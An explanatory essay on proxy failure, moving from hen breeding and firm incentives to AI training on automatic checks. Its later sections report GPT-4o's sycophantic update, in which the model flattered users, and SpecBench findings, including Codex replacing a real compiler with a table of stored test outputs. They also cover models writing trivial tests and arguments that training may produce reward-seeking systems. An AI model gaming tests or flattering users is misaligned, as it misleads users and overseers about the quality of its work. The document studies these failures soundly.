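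William Muir, an animal geneticist at Purdue University, began a selection experiment on hens in 1982. He housed each family, the daughters of one father, together in a cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole. In a 1996 paper, he reported that annual mortality had fallen from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the third. Yearly output rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen placed in a cage. Most of this gain came from hens living longer, since average survival doubled while the daily laying rate rose by about a third.

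A fall in mortality this large is hard to attribute entirely to one generation of genetic change. Muir's unselected hens lived alone, so their mortality could not show whether conditions in the shared cages had improved. A companion study by James Craig and Muir provides better evidence because selected hens, unselected hens and a commercial strain all lived in the same kind of shared cage. The selected hens had the lowest mortality.

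The cage mates in Muir's experiment were sisters or half-sisters, so a gene for bullying tended to harm other carriers of the same gene. The result is often described as proof of group selection, but it therefore also fits kin selection, which explains restraint by its benefit to relatives. Later work made this dispute less important by measuring how hens' genes affect their neighbours. In 2007 Piter Bijma, Muir and colleagues estimated these effects on survival in another population of laying hens with high mortality from pecking. They found that the usual analysis, which counts only the effect of a hen's genes on her own survival, missed two thirds of the heritable variation a breeder could have used.

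### When selection of groups is too slow

Muir selected cages every generation, as often as a breeder would have selected individual hens. Markets and natural selection usually act more slowly. John and colleagues describe a company that wants profit, judges its sales department by revenue, and lets the department judge its staff by the number of calls they make. Staff might keep calls short to make more of them, and lose sales as a result. If this costs the company enough, its managers will change the measure or the company will fail. John and colleagues call this a *proxy cascade*, in which selection at the top limits how far the proxies below can diverge from their goals.

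Whether competition between firms reduces gaming depends on how fast employees shift between firms compared with how fast gaming spreads within them. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each, and 20 percent of staff game the proxy in one and 80 percent in the other. Over a year, those shares rise to 25 and 84 percent. If the firm with less gaming also grows to 150 employees while the other shrinks to 50, the overall share falls from 50 to 40 percent, even though it rose in both firms. If the sizes change only to 105 and 95, the overall share rises to 53 percent. The firm with less gaming would have to take about 15 employees from the other that year to keep the overall share constant.

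Competition between firms also becomes less useful for correcting a proxy as the firms become more alike. If gaming rises from 90 to 91 percent in one firm and from 95 to 95.5 percent in another, the better firm would have to grow by a third to offset this small increase. Slow failure is therefore more harmful, because by the time one firm fails, its competitors may have the same problem.

Sometimes there is no higher level of selection. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, points out that academia or the market as a whole, unlike a firm, does not usually compete with a rival system that could replace it. This is a good reason not to assume a measure works just because it has lasted. Even where selection at a higher level is fast, it may favour another proxy, such as profit. A profitable firm can still pollute, and the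 market will not correct this unless pollution costs the firm money.

Natural selection can also be too slow to help people already affected. In a commentary on John and colleagues, George Ainslie gives the example of a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations. The gene may be an evolutionary correction to addiction, but such corrections take generations.

### Several measures, random measures and hidden ones

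Another way to limit displacement is to use more than one measure. In a second commentary, the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit discuss animal welfare science, which relied for years on signs of stress such as hormone levels. These were easy to measure objectively but led researchers to neglect whether animals had any positive experiences. Browning and Veit argue, without testing it, that a few carefully chosen measures of different aspects of welfare could be stable, so researchers would not have to keep searching for new ones.

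The benefit of using several proxies depends on whether they have different flaws. Suppose five proxies each equal the goal plus an independent error, and the goal and the errors all have the same variance. At the same selection intensity, selecting on the average of the five improves the goal about 29 percent faster than selecting on one. Selecting on one of the five at random each round requires one measurement per candidate instead of five. It improves the goal no faster than a single fixed proxy, but it spreads the selection for error over five different errors. This helps if a small amount of each error is harmless but a large amount of one is harmful. If all five proxies share the same flaw, neither method removes it.

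Random choice works differently on people who plan. Suppose the worker from the multitask model has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and the employer can now measure both. If the employer pays 4 an hour for one task, chosen at random, and the worker does not know which, an hour on either earns an expected bonus of 2, so she has no reason to move away from an even split. An even split also avoids risk, because it earns her a bonus of 20 whichever task the employer picks. But she would still take hours away from a third task that the employer never measures.

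The evolutionary biologist David Haig argues in another commentary on John and colleagues that people may strive harder for excellence when they do not know how someone will judge them. But while secret criteria make it harder for candidates to cheat, they also make it easier for judges to favour their friends, so a university that hides its hiring criteria may replace one kind of corruption with another. The university could instead keep a measure out of hiring decisions and use it only to check the results, much as AI developers test systems on questions kept out of training.

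### The proxy treadmill

When gaming makes a measure less informative, its users can demand a higher score or add another measure, which candidates then learn to game. John and colleagues call this cycle the *proxy treadmill*. In their clearest example, mothers' bodies once used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable, and embryos evolved to produce a similar hormone. Mothers came to require more of it, and embryos came to produce very large amounts in a form that lasts longer in the blood.

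Escalation wastes effort even if the measure still works. If every applicant publishes ten more papers, the ranking may stay the same despite all the extra work. One institution can't easily withdraw alone. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, but other universities did not follow, and it eventually gave up. Adding measures also leaves people less time for their work, because they have to spend more time documenting it.

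Still, the treadmill can produce useful results. John and colleagues cite the twentieth-century contest between drug companies and regulators. Companies repeatedly found ways around the rules, and regulators responded with new ones, yet medicines became much safer than when people sold arsenic as a cure-all.

Keith Harris, who studies the evolution of signals, argues in a commentary that the outcome depends on how fast a signal grows, how fast it becomes easier to produce, and how fast observers stop trusting it. A signal that is hard to produce can remain reliable if it stays hard. If it becomes easier as fast as candidates increase it, the difficulty no longer restrains them. Polished writing probably became a weaker sign of careful research in this way once language models made it easy to produce. Bad signals persist longest when observers are slow to change what they trust.

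### The case for a single mechanism

John and colleagues think all these cases are instances of *proxy failure*. In each, a regulator uses the proxy to reward or select agents. The regulator may be a government, a peahen or part of the brain, and the agents may be people, peacocks or competing habits. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it that do not serve the goal equally well. The researchers expect such ways to be more common in complex systems, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

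Pressure on a proxy does not always cause it to displace the goal. John and colleagues stress that proxy failure is often only partial, a broader category than displacement. They compare the term to "market failure", which does not mean that a market has stopped working. A score may inflate while the ranking stays informative, or the proxy may depend so directly on the goal that nobody can fake it. The regulator may also tolerate some error, or lose ground to competitors if it uses bad measures.

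In one of several serious objections in the commentaries, the psychologist Bruce Burns compares proxies with mental shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. These shortcuts lead to mistakes but do not get worse with use, which Burns explains by saying that a person's memory is not in conflict with the rest of their mind. If so, the remedy may be to align people's goals instead of looking for a better proxy. Conflicting goals plausibly explain what happened with the rat catchers of Hanoi, who wanted the bounty more than they wanted fewer rats. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because dairy cows' fertility fell even though the cows had no goals that conflicted with the farmers'.

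The social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols thinks the problem often lies in the goal. He argues that no measure can fully capture justice or liberty, and that institutions can survive for centuries on an illusion of achieving them. John and colleagues accept in their reply that proxies can legitimise power, but say an ideal can be worth approximating even if nobody can reach it. That seems right, but the objection still weakens their claim about higher-level selection, because if an institution can survive by appearing to succeed, its survival is poor evidence that its proxies serve the goal.

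Other critics question whose goal counts. Tuomas Pernu notes that addiction is a success for the brain's dopamine system. John and colleagues agree that any claim of failure depends on choosing a goal, and that a failure for one part of a system can be a success for another. Their answer is reasonable, but it means that we can use the theory to identify a failure only after specifying the goal independently of what the system does.

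Jakob Kapeller and colleagues point out that a proxy can also be bad for reasons unrelated to selection on it. John and colleagues now call this *open* failure, and call it *closed* failure when a proxy gets worse because people or processes optimise it. Relying more on a poor proxy may still help when the failure is open, but tends to make a closed failure worse.

The larger weakness is that John and colleagues describe a pressure and many possible constraints without predicting which will be stronger. They say they do not know what a formal model of their general mechanism would look like, though Braganza, a coauthor, had already built a model of a narrower case.

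### Where Braganza's model comes to rest

Braganza adds to Smaldino and McElreath's model the possibility that researchers care about the truth. Each of 100 simulated agents chooses how hard to work and wants both to do well on the proxy and to serve the goal. Agents who score too low on the proxy may lose their place to newcomers, who inherit the practices of successful agents with small random changes.

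In Braganza's model, a practice is a direction of work, expressed as an angle. Work at 0° raises the proxy most efficiently. The goal has its own angle, and the larger it is, the worse the proxy. If the goal is also at 0°, the proxy is perfect. If the goal is at 90°, work aimed only at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it harms the goal. Braganza's main example puts the goal at 45°.

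Without any concern for the goal, practices would evolve all the way to 0°. With a moderate concern, they stopped short of that, even after 10,000 steps. A simpler version of the model, in which agents get a fixed reward per unit of proxy, shows why. Suppose an agent values a unit of the goal as much as a unit of the proxy, and effort becomes more tiring the more of it the agent makes. With average talent, the agent's best effort is

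effort = 5 × (cos(45° − direction) + cos(direction))

| Direction of work | Effort | Proxy output | Goal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 0° | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

An agent who works only for the proxy uses every hour efficiently but is less motivated, because the work does little for something the agent cares about. Proxy output is highest at 11.25°, so selection on the proxy stops there. The general rule for this simpler version is

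tan(2 × resting direction) = *g* sin γ ÷ (*k* + *g* cos γ)

Here γ is the goal angle, *g* is how much agents care about the goal, and *k* is the reward for the proxy. The resting direction moves to about 15° if agents care twice as much about the goal, and to about 4° if the reward for the proxy is four times as large.

Braganza's full simulations also showed that the resting point depended mainly on the quality of the proxy and the agents' concern for the goal. Fiercer competition brought the system to that point faster but hardly moved it. This does not mean that larger bonuses are harmless, because competition there changes the share of agents who lose, not the reward per unit of proxy. Letting agents choose their own practices, instead of only inheriting them, roughly doubled the resting angle, which helped the goal.

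Very strong competition also discouraged many agents, who then worked less. In the short run, agents served the goal best when about 60 percent of them counted as losers, but in the long run the best share was about 20 percent. Braganza calls the point where the system settles *lock-in*, because it stays there even though its members know they could serve the goal better.

Braganza thinks this partial decline fits the record of research methods better than the complete collapse Smaldino and McElreath describe. That record is weak support, because there are simpler explanations for why statistical power has stayed flat. The model also gives every agent the same fixed concern for the goal, so it cannot show what happens if competition drives out the people who care most. Nor does it limit the decline when the candidates have no concern for the goal. Dairy cattle have none (*g* is zero), so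 only the farmer's choice of what to select on can stop the decline.

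## What AI training on checkable tasks selects for

Braganza's simulated researchers always care about the goal. A language model may also start with habits that serve the goal, such as explaining its code as good programmers do, but training can change any of these habits.

### Training on automatic checks

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then usually train it to imitate good answers before using reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how AI companies shifted their effort from ever larger pretraining runs towards reinforcement learning, which greatly improved models' ability to reason mathematically and carry out software tasks.

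Much of this reinforcement learning uses problems whose solutions a computer can verify, such as programming tasks with tests or mathematical questions with known answers. In one common method, the model makes perhaps sixteen attempts at each problem, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. If four pass, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes each passing attempt more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failing attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

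The score applies to the whole attempt, so a passing program's bad habits get the same credit as its good ones. Over many problems, training favours habits associated with a higher pass rate. If all sixteen attempts pass, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from the problem, even if some programs are far easier to read than others.

When a computer can't verify an answer, developers often use a reward model trained on human judgments. Either way, the score arrives within seconds or minutes, but the goal takes longer to observe.

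| Output | Proxy | Goal | When the goal becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Tests passed | Software that works and that people can keep changing | Months or years later |
| Mathematical answers | Match with the known answer | Sound reasoning | When someone checks the steps or relies on them |
| Conversations | Reward model's score | Answers that leave people better off | Days to years later |

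Some checks test nearly everything the goal requires. If the goal is a valid proof of a precisely stated theorem, a formal proof checker verifies almost immediately that the goal has been met, and selecting more strongly for proofs that pass does no harm. The goals in the table, however, include things their checks don't test.

### How training differs from hiring and management

Training can run far more trials than any human institution. An employee would probably never stumble on a shortcut that turns up once in 100,000 attempts, but a model that makes a million attempts will find it about ten times. If it scores well, it can then spread quickly. Suppose a shortcut passes the check 60 percent of the time and an honest solution 50 percent, and the model takes the shortcut once in a thousand attempts. In a simple model of reinforcement learning,

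new odds of the shortcut = old odds × e^(step size × difference in pass rate)

With a step size of 1, each update multiplies the odds that the model takes the shortcut by about 1.1. After 100 updates, it takes the shortcut 96 percent of the time. A university that hired once a year would need a century to complete 100 rounds of hiring.

Gaming a measure is often tedious, which discourages people from doing much of it, but a model will write thousands of lines of pointless code if that raises its score.

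During training, an algorithm updates the model directly from the score, usually without anyone looking at the individual attempt. When a hospital misses a target, by contrast, managers decide what to do, and staff can object to an instruction that would harm patients. AI developers do choose the rewards, inspect the finished model and decide whether to release it, but all of these safeguards failed at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in April 2025.

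### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

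OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was a sensible proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

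Two changes to the reward can together reverse which answer training favours, even if neither would do so alone. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings favour the flattering answer by 0.5. If ratings get 20 percent of the weight, the frank answer still scores higher by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If a second change shifts another 20 percent of the weight to a signal that also favours flattery by 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.02. Training would then start to push the model toward flattery.

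Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, as they do with each new one. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

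OpenAI had favourable numbers for the model, but a few people were uneasy about it. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". It spent two days monitoring the full release, and by Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

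The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups tends to do well in such a trial whether or not it has become more useful, much as Chicago's pupils improved on the test their schools prepared them for. A *held-out evaluation*, whose results are not used to improve the system, should also measure something other than the reward.

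The ratings also came too early, because people rate an answer right after reading it, while the harm from bad advice or encouragement may take weeks to appear. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the explanation includes no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The explanation is therefore good evidence about why the checks failed, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs signal contributed.

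The correction was much faster than the forty years that dairy breeders took, because OpenAI could withdraw every copy of the model at once and flattery is easy to notice in a single conversation. A model with a fault that took a year to appear would have passed the same tests and stayed in use much longer. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if its metrics looked good.

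### Visible and hidden tests

In programming, researchers can measure the gap between proxy and goal more directly, by writing extra tests that the AI system never sees. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 tasks for coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and revise their work. The tasks range from a data file reader of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system core of about 110,000.

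For each task, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests that it can run any number of times. The visible tests check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine features but require nothing outside the specification. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test would require all three in a single query. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

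The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and hidden scores. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, and the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it was a poor predictor of the gap in any particular run.

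The most extreme example involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

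Codex was working inside a search procedure that generated many versions and kept building on those that scored best. Earlier in the same run, it had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search chose the lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. In that single step, the proxy displaced the goal, as the visible test score rose from 53 to 97 percent and the hidden test score fell from 43 percent to zero.

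Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table.

Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. The hidden tests are harder, so even an agent that tried to meet the whole specification could do worse on them. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation because they could satisfy simple tests but were less able to build a coherent system. A gap shows that the visible tests overstate how good a program is, but it doesn't show why.

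The effect of longer searches is better evidence that selection on the tests contributes to the gap. If agents merely needed more time, the gap should have shrunk as they kept working, but it did not reliably shrink, and the worst gaps often grew. An earlier study in the same paper found a similar pattern for kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents tried to make each kernel faster in isolation, while the researchers measured whether it sped up the training of a complete AI model. As the search went on, it became more common for a kernel to run faster in isolation without speeding up training, and the difference between the two success rates grew from 26 percent after 10 steps to 58 percent after 100.

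Some of those cases may be harmless. If a kernel takes 1 percent of the running time, doubling its speed saves only half a percent overall, which could disappear in measurement noise. Others were real failures, in which a change improved the isolated test result but broke something else or slowed the whole system.

Better tests helped only sometimes. When the researchers gave agents visible tests that combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9. For the compiler it rose by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands at once. In the earlier study, the researchers asked the agent to review its own work for signs of hacking whenever its score improved. This reduced hacking on the kernel tasks from 79 to 59 percent of cases, but increased it from 44 to 65 percent on another set of programming problems.

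Even a large collection of tests can omit something important. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using more than 900 existing test programs as a guide, and the compiler passed all of them. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 98 percent of the visible tests and 83 percent of the hidden ones, but it failed almost entirely on programs that a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a function call with too many arguments and a variable defined twice. The original test programs were all valid, so none of them checked whether the compiler rejected invalid code.

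SpecBench measures what happens when a search selects programs by their test results. The search does not change the underlying language models, so SpecBench can't show that training on tests made them worse at everything else. In the MONA study's programming experiment, by contrast, training taught a model to write trivial tests that its own faulty program could pass.

### Code that maintainers would accept

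Much of what programmers want from code is hard to test automatically, even with hidden tests. For example, other people must be able to read the code, and later changes should not break it. In open-source software, volunteers called *maintainers* judge these qualities when they decide whether to accept a proposed change.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared automated tests with human review. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. Its solutions passed all the tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to use. Even the four that had passed would have needed an average of 26 minutes' further work, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on a typical task. All four lacked adequate tests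 of their own, and three had poor documentation.

The sample was tiny, and METR's staff were not the projects' maintainers. In a larger comparison, METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68 percent of these. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68 percent baseline, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

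After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the tests did. Some of the rejected changes only had poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the original problem.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. This was probably a small problem in METR's comparison. When maintainers reviewed a sample of changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid change for only 1 of 27 problems. The errors in this benchmark therefore mostly made the models look better than they were.

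METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. Clearer instructions might also have prevented many rejections. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and several generations of models have since replaced it. The comparison is strong evidence that test results overstated the usefulness of those models' code, but only indirect evidence about training, because METR did not compare models trained on tests with similar models trained another way.

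The multitask model suggests that training on tests alone would erode qualities the tests miss if those qualities use time or text that the agent needs to pass. If good documentation uses none of that time or text, training does not select against it, and the habit may survive from pretraining. If the agent has a limited budget and documentation uses some of it, attempts that skip documentation will pass slightly more often, and training will gradually make skipping it more common. The loss would be largest for qualities that take a lot of time or text and affect the tests little, such as a careful overall design.

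A design's value may not show until someone has to change the program a year later, and neither METR study followed code for that long. A maintainer's decision is also a proxy, though a better one than the tests, because it is an experienced person's forecast of how the code will turn out.

Developers could add documentation and readability to the reward by having a language model judge them. METR notes that if such judges work well, the gap between test results and human review might not last. But the judge would be another reward model, and training hard against its scores could produce the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

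### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In November 2026, the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training on automatic checks would be an obvious cause. But there is much better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing.

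METR's 2026 comparison offers some support for both. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the models' adjusted score from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their score on the tests, but this difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a margin of error several times as large. METR treats the result as only weak evidence.

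Other findings suggest that the open-ended qualities were improving too. The main advance from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests did not measure. In SpecBench, stronger models did better on the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps. In its earlier study, METR saw the agent make partial progress on documentation and similar goals, and thought that its performance on these might be improving about as fast as its ability to pass tests, but from a lower starting point.

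A constant lag of this kind can look like a growing gap. Suppose scores on checkable tasks are 10, 30, 70, 90 and 97 percent in successive years, and scores on open-ended tasks follow the same course one year later. From the second year on, the gap is 20, 40, 20 and then 7 points. Someone who measured only the second and third years would conclude that the gap was growing, or that it was shrinking if they measured only the last two.

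This could reconcile METR's results with SpecBench's. METR studied models whose test scores were still rising quickly. In SpecBench, nearly every model had reached the top of the visible scale, so any improvement on the hidden tests necessarily narrowed the gap. Neither pattern shows whether open-ended ability is falling further behind in time. That would require comparing how many months each kind of ability takes to reach the same level.

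Tests of newer models might settle the question, but these models are harder to evaluate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure. Human review takes much longer than automatic testing, so evidence about open-ended work will usually be older and more limited. It is reasonable to believe that the gap is real, but it is not yet clear whether it is growing.

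### Perplexity as a limit on capability

Anyone who wants to limit how capable AI systems become faces the same difficulty, because a limit needs a measure of capability. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure based on pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict text, so developers should track how well their models predict it.

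*Perplexity* measures this. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each correct next piece of text, its perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report its natural logarithm, called the *loss*, which is 0.69 here and falls as prediction improves.

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, so a model can't do well by memorising it. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further major capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until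 they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on November 30, with safeguards before each step.

Loss is quick and precise to measure, and it can reveal a change early. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

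Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious problems with using it as a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, so it does not reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, using figures from *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the reply.

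| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different capabilities. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

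Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the number by changing how they arrange training or format the evaluation. A company that wants to stay within a limit would try to make its model's predictions look worse, the reverse of the usual gaming. For instance, it could raise the loss on a sample of code by leaving some code out of pretraining, then teach the model to program later.

Comparing companies is hard even if nobody games the measure. Models read text in pieces called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides it into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Measuring loss per word or per character would remove this difference, but each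 company also tests on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks only the trends are comparable.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The multitask model would predict the same shift. A lot of reinforcement learning relies on the tests and reward models discussed above, so the limit could lead to more of the kind of training in which a proxy is most likely to displace the goal.

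Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so these objections mainly apply to a limit on perplexity alone. Kaplan would track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Combining measures in this way would capture gains from reinforcement learning, but some of them would be harder to standardise than loss. Companies would also have a reason to score themselves favourably. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan, unlike OpenAI's leaders, suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

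## Whether training favours systems that pursue the proxy itself

When OpenAI's agent Codex replaced a working compiler with a table of stored answers, its test score rose. The score alone does not show what the agent was aiming at, if anything. Training selects behaviour that scores well, almost by definition, but it is a much stronger claim that training selects systems that want the score. Decades of selective breeding have made dairy cows give far more milk without making them want to give it.

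Here, a system "wants" or "pursues" something if it tends to choose actions that it expects to bring that thing about. This does not require feelings or even a consistent long-term plan. An agent that pursues reward differs from one that has only learned a rewarded habit, and the difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose an agent has learned to store test answers, and its developers announce that they will now reward short programs instead. An agent acting from habit will keep storing answers for a while, but one that pursues reward will start writing short programs at once.

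### What evolution selects and what animals pursue

Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies, but very few people try to have as many descendants as possible. They mostly pursue food, sex, comfort and status, which were good proxies for reproductive success for most of human history. The taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to sweets, and contraception lets them have sex without having children.

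In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce an AI system that pursues a proxy for the objective it was trained on. Training searches for a network that scores well, and that network may itself search for actions that achieve some objective. The network's objective has to agree with the score only during training. They expected a proxy because it may be simpler to represent than what training selects for, and quicker to act on. For example, babies who cared only about their number of descendants would have to work out how pain affects that number before they learned not to stub their toes.

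In a small example from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which was easier than recognising a coin and had always earned the reward during training.

The reward in AI training is itself a proxy, and a system may learn to pursue a proxy for that reward. A literal analogy with evolution suggests that trained systems will pursue things that accompanied reward in training, such as passing tests or sounding confident, rather than reward itself, just as people do not pursue reproductive success. But early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas a language model's training data includes a lot about rewards, graders and how developers train models. A language model could therefore aim at reward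 directly.

### Reward as a cause of habits

The AI researcher Alex Turner objected in 2022 to the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. In Turner's account, reward changes a network by strengthening whatever computations led to it. A cleaning robot that earns reward for picking up rubbish may develop a circuit that moves its arm whenever the robot sees rubbish nearby, and that circuit need not represent reward. Training can also only strengthen behaviour the system has tried, so a robot that has never tampered with its reward counter gets no reinforcement for doing so.

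Turner's argument is a good reason not to infer an aim from a high score, but it does not rule out reward-seeking. If a system happens to reason about what its grader will reward, and this leads to a higher reward, training strengthens that reasoning as it would any other computation that raised reward. The argument does not establish which computations training will favour.

### The behavioural selection model

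In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* to compare the possibilities. They treat a system's motivations as parts of a network that compete for influence over the system's behaviour. A motivation gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. They draw a causal graph of what follows from the agent's actions:

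actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence after release → long-term effects

One way to judge a motivation is to place its aim on a causal graph of training and ask whether pursuing that aim would also cause the agent to be selected. An agent that aims to pass tests does fairly well, because passing tests raises the reward. For an agent that aims at a high number in the log files, the outcome depends on whether it can edit the logs. If it can, it gets what it wants without affecting the reward that training uses, so training does not strengthen the aim. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the reward.

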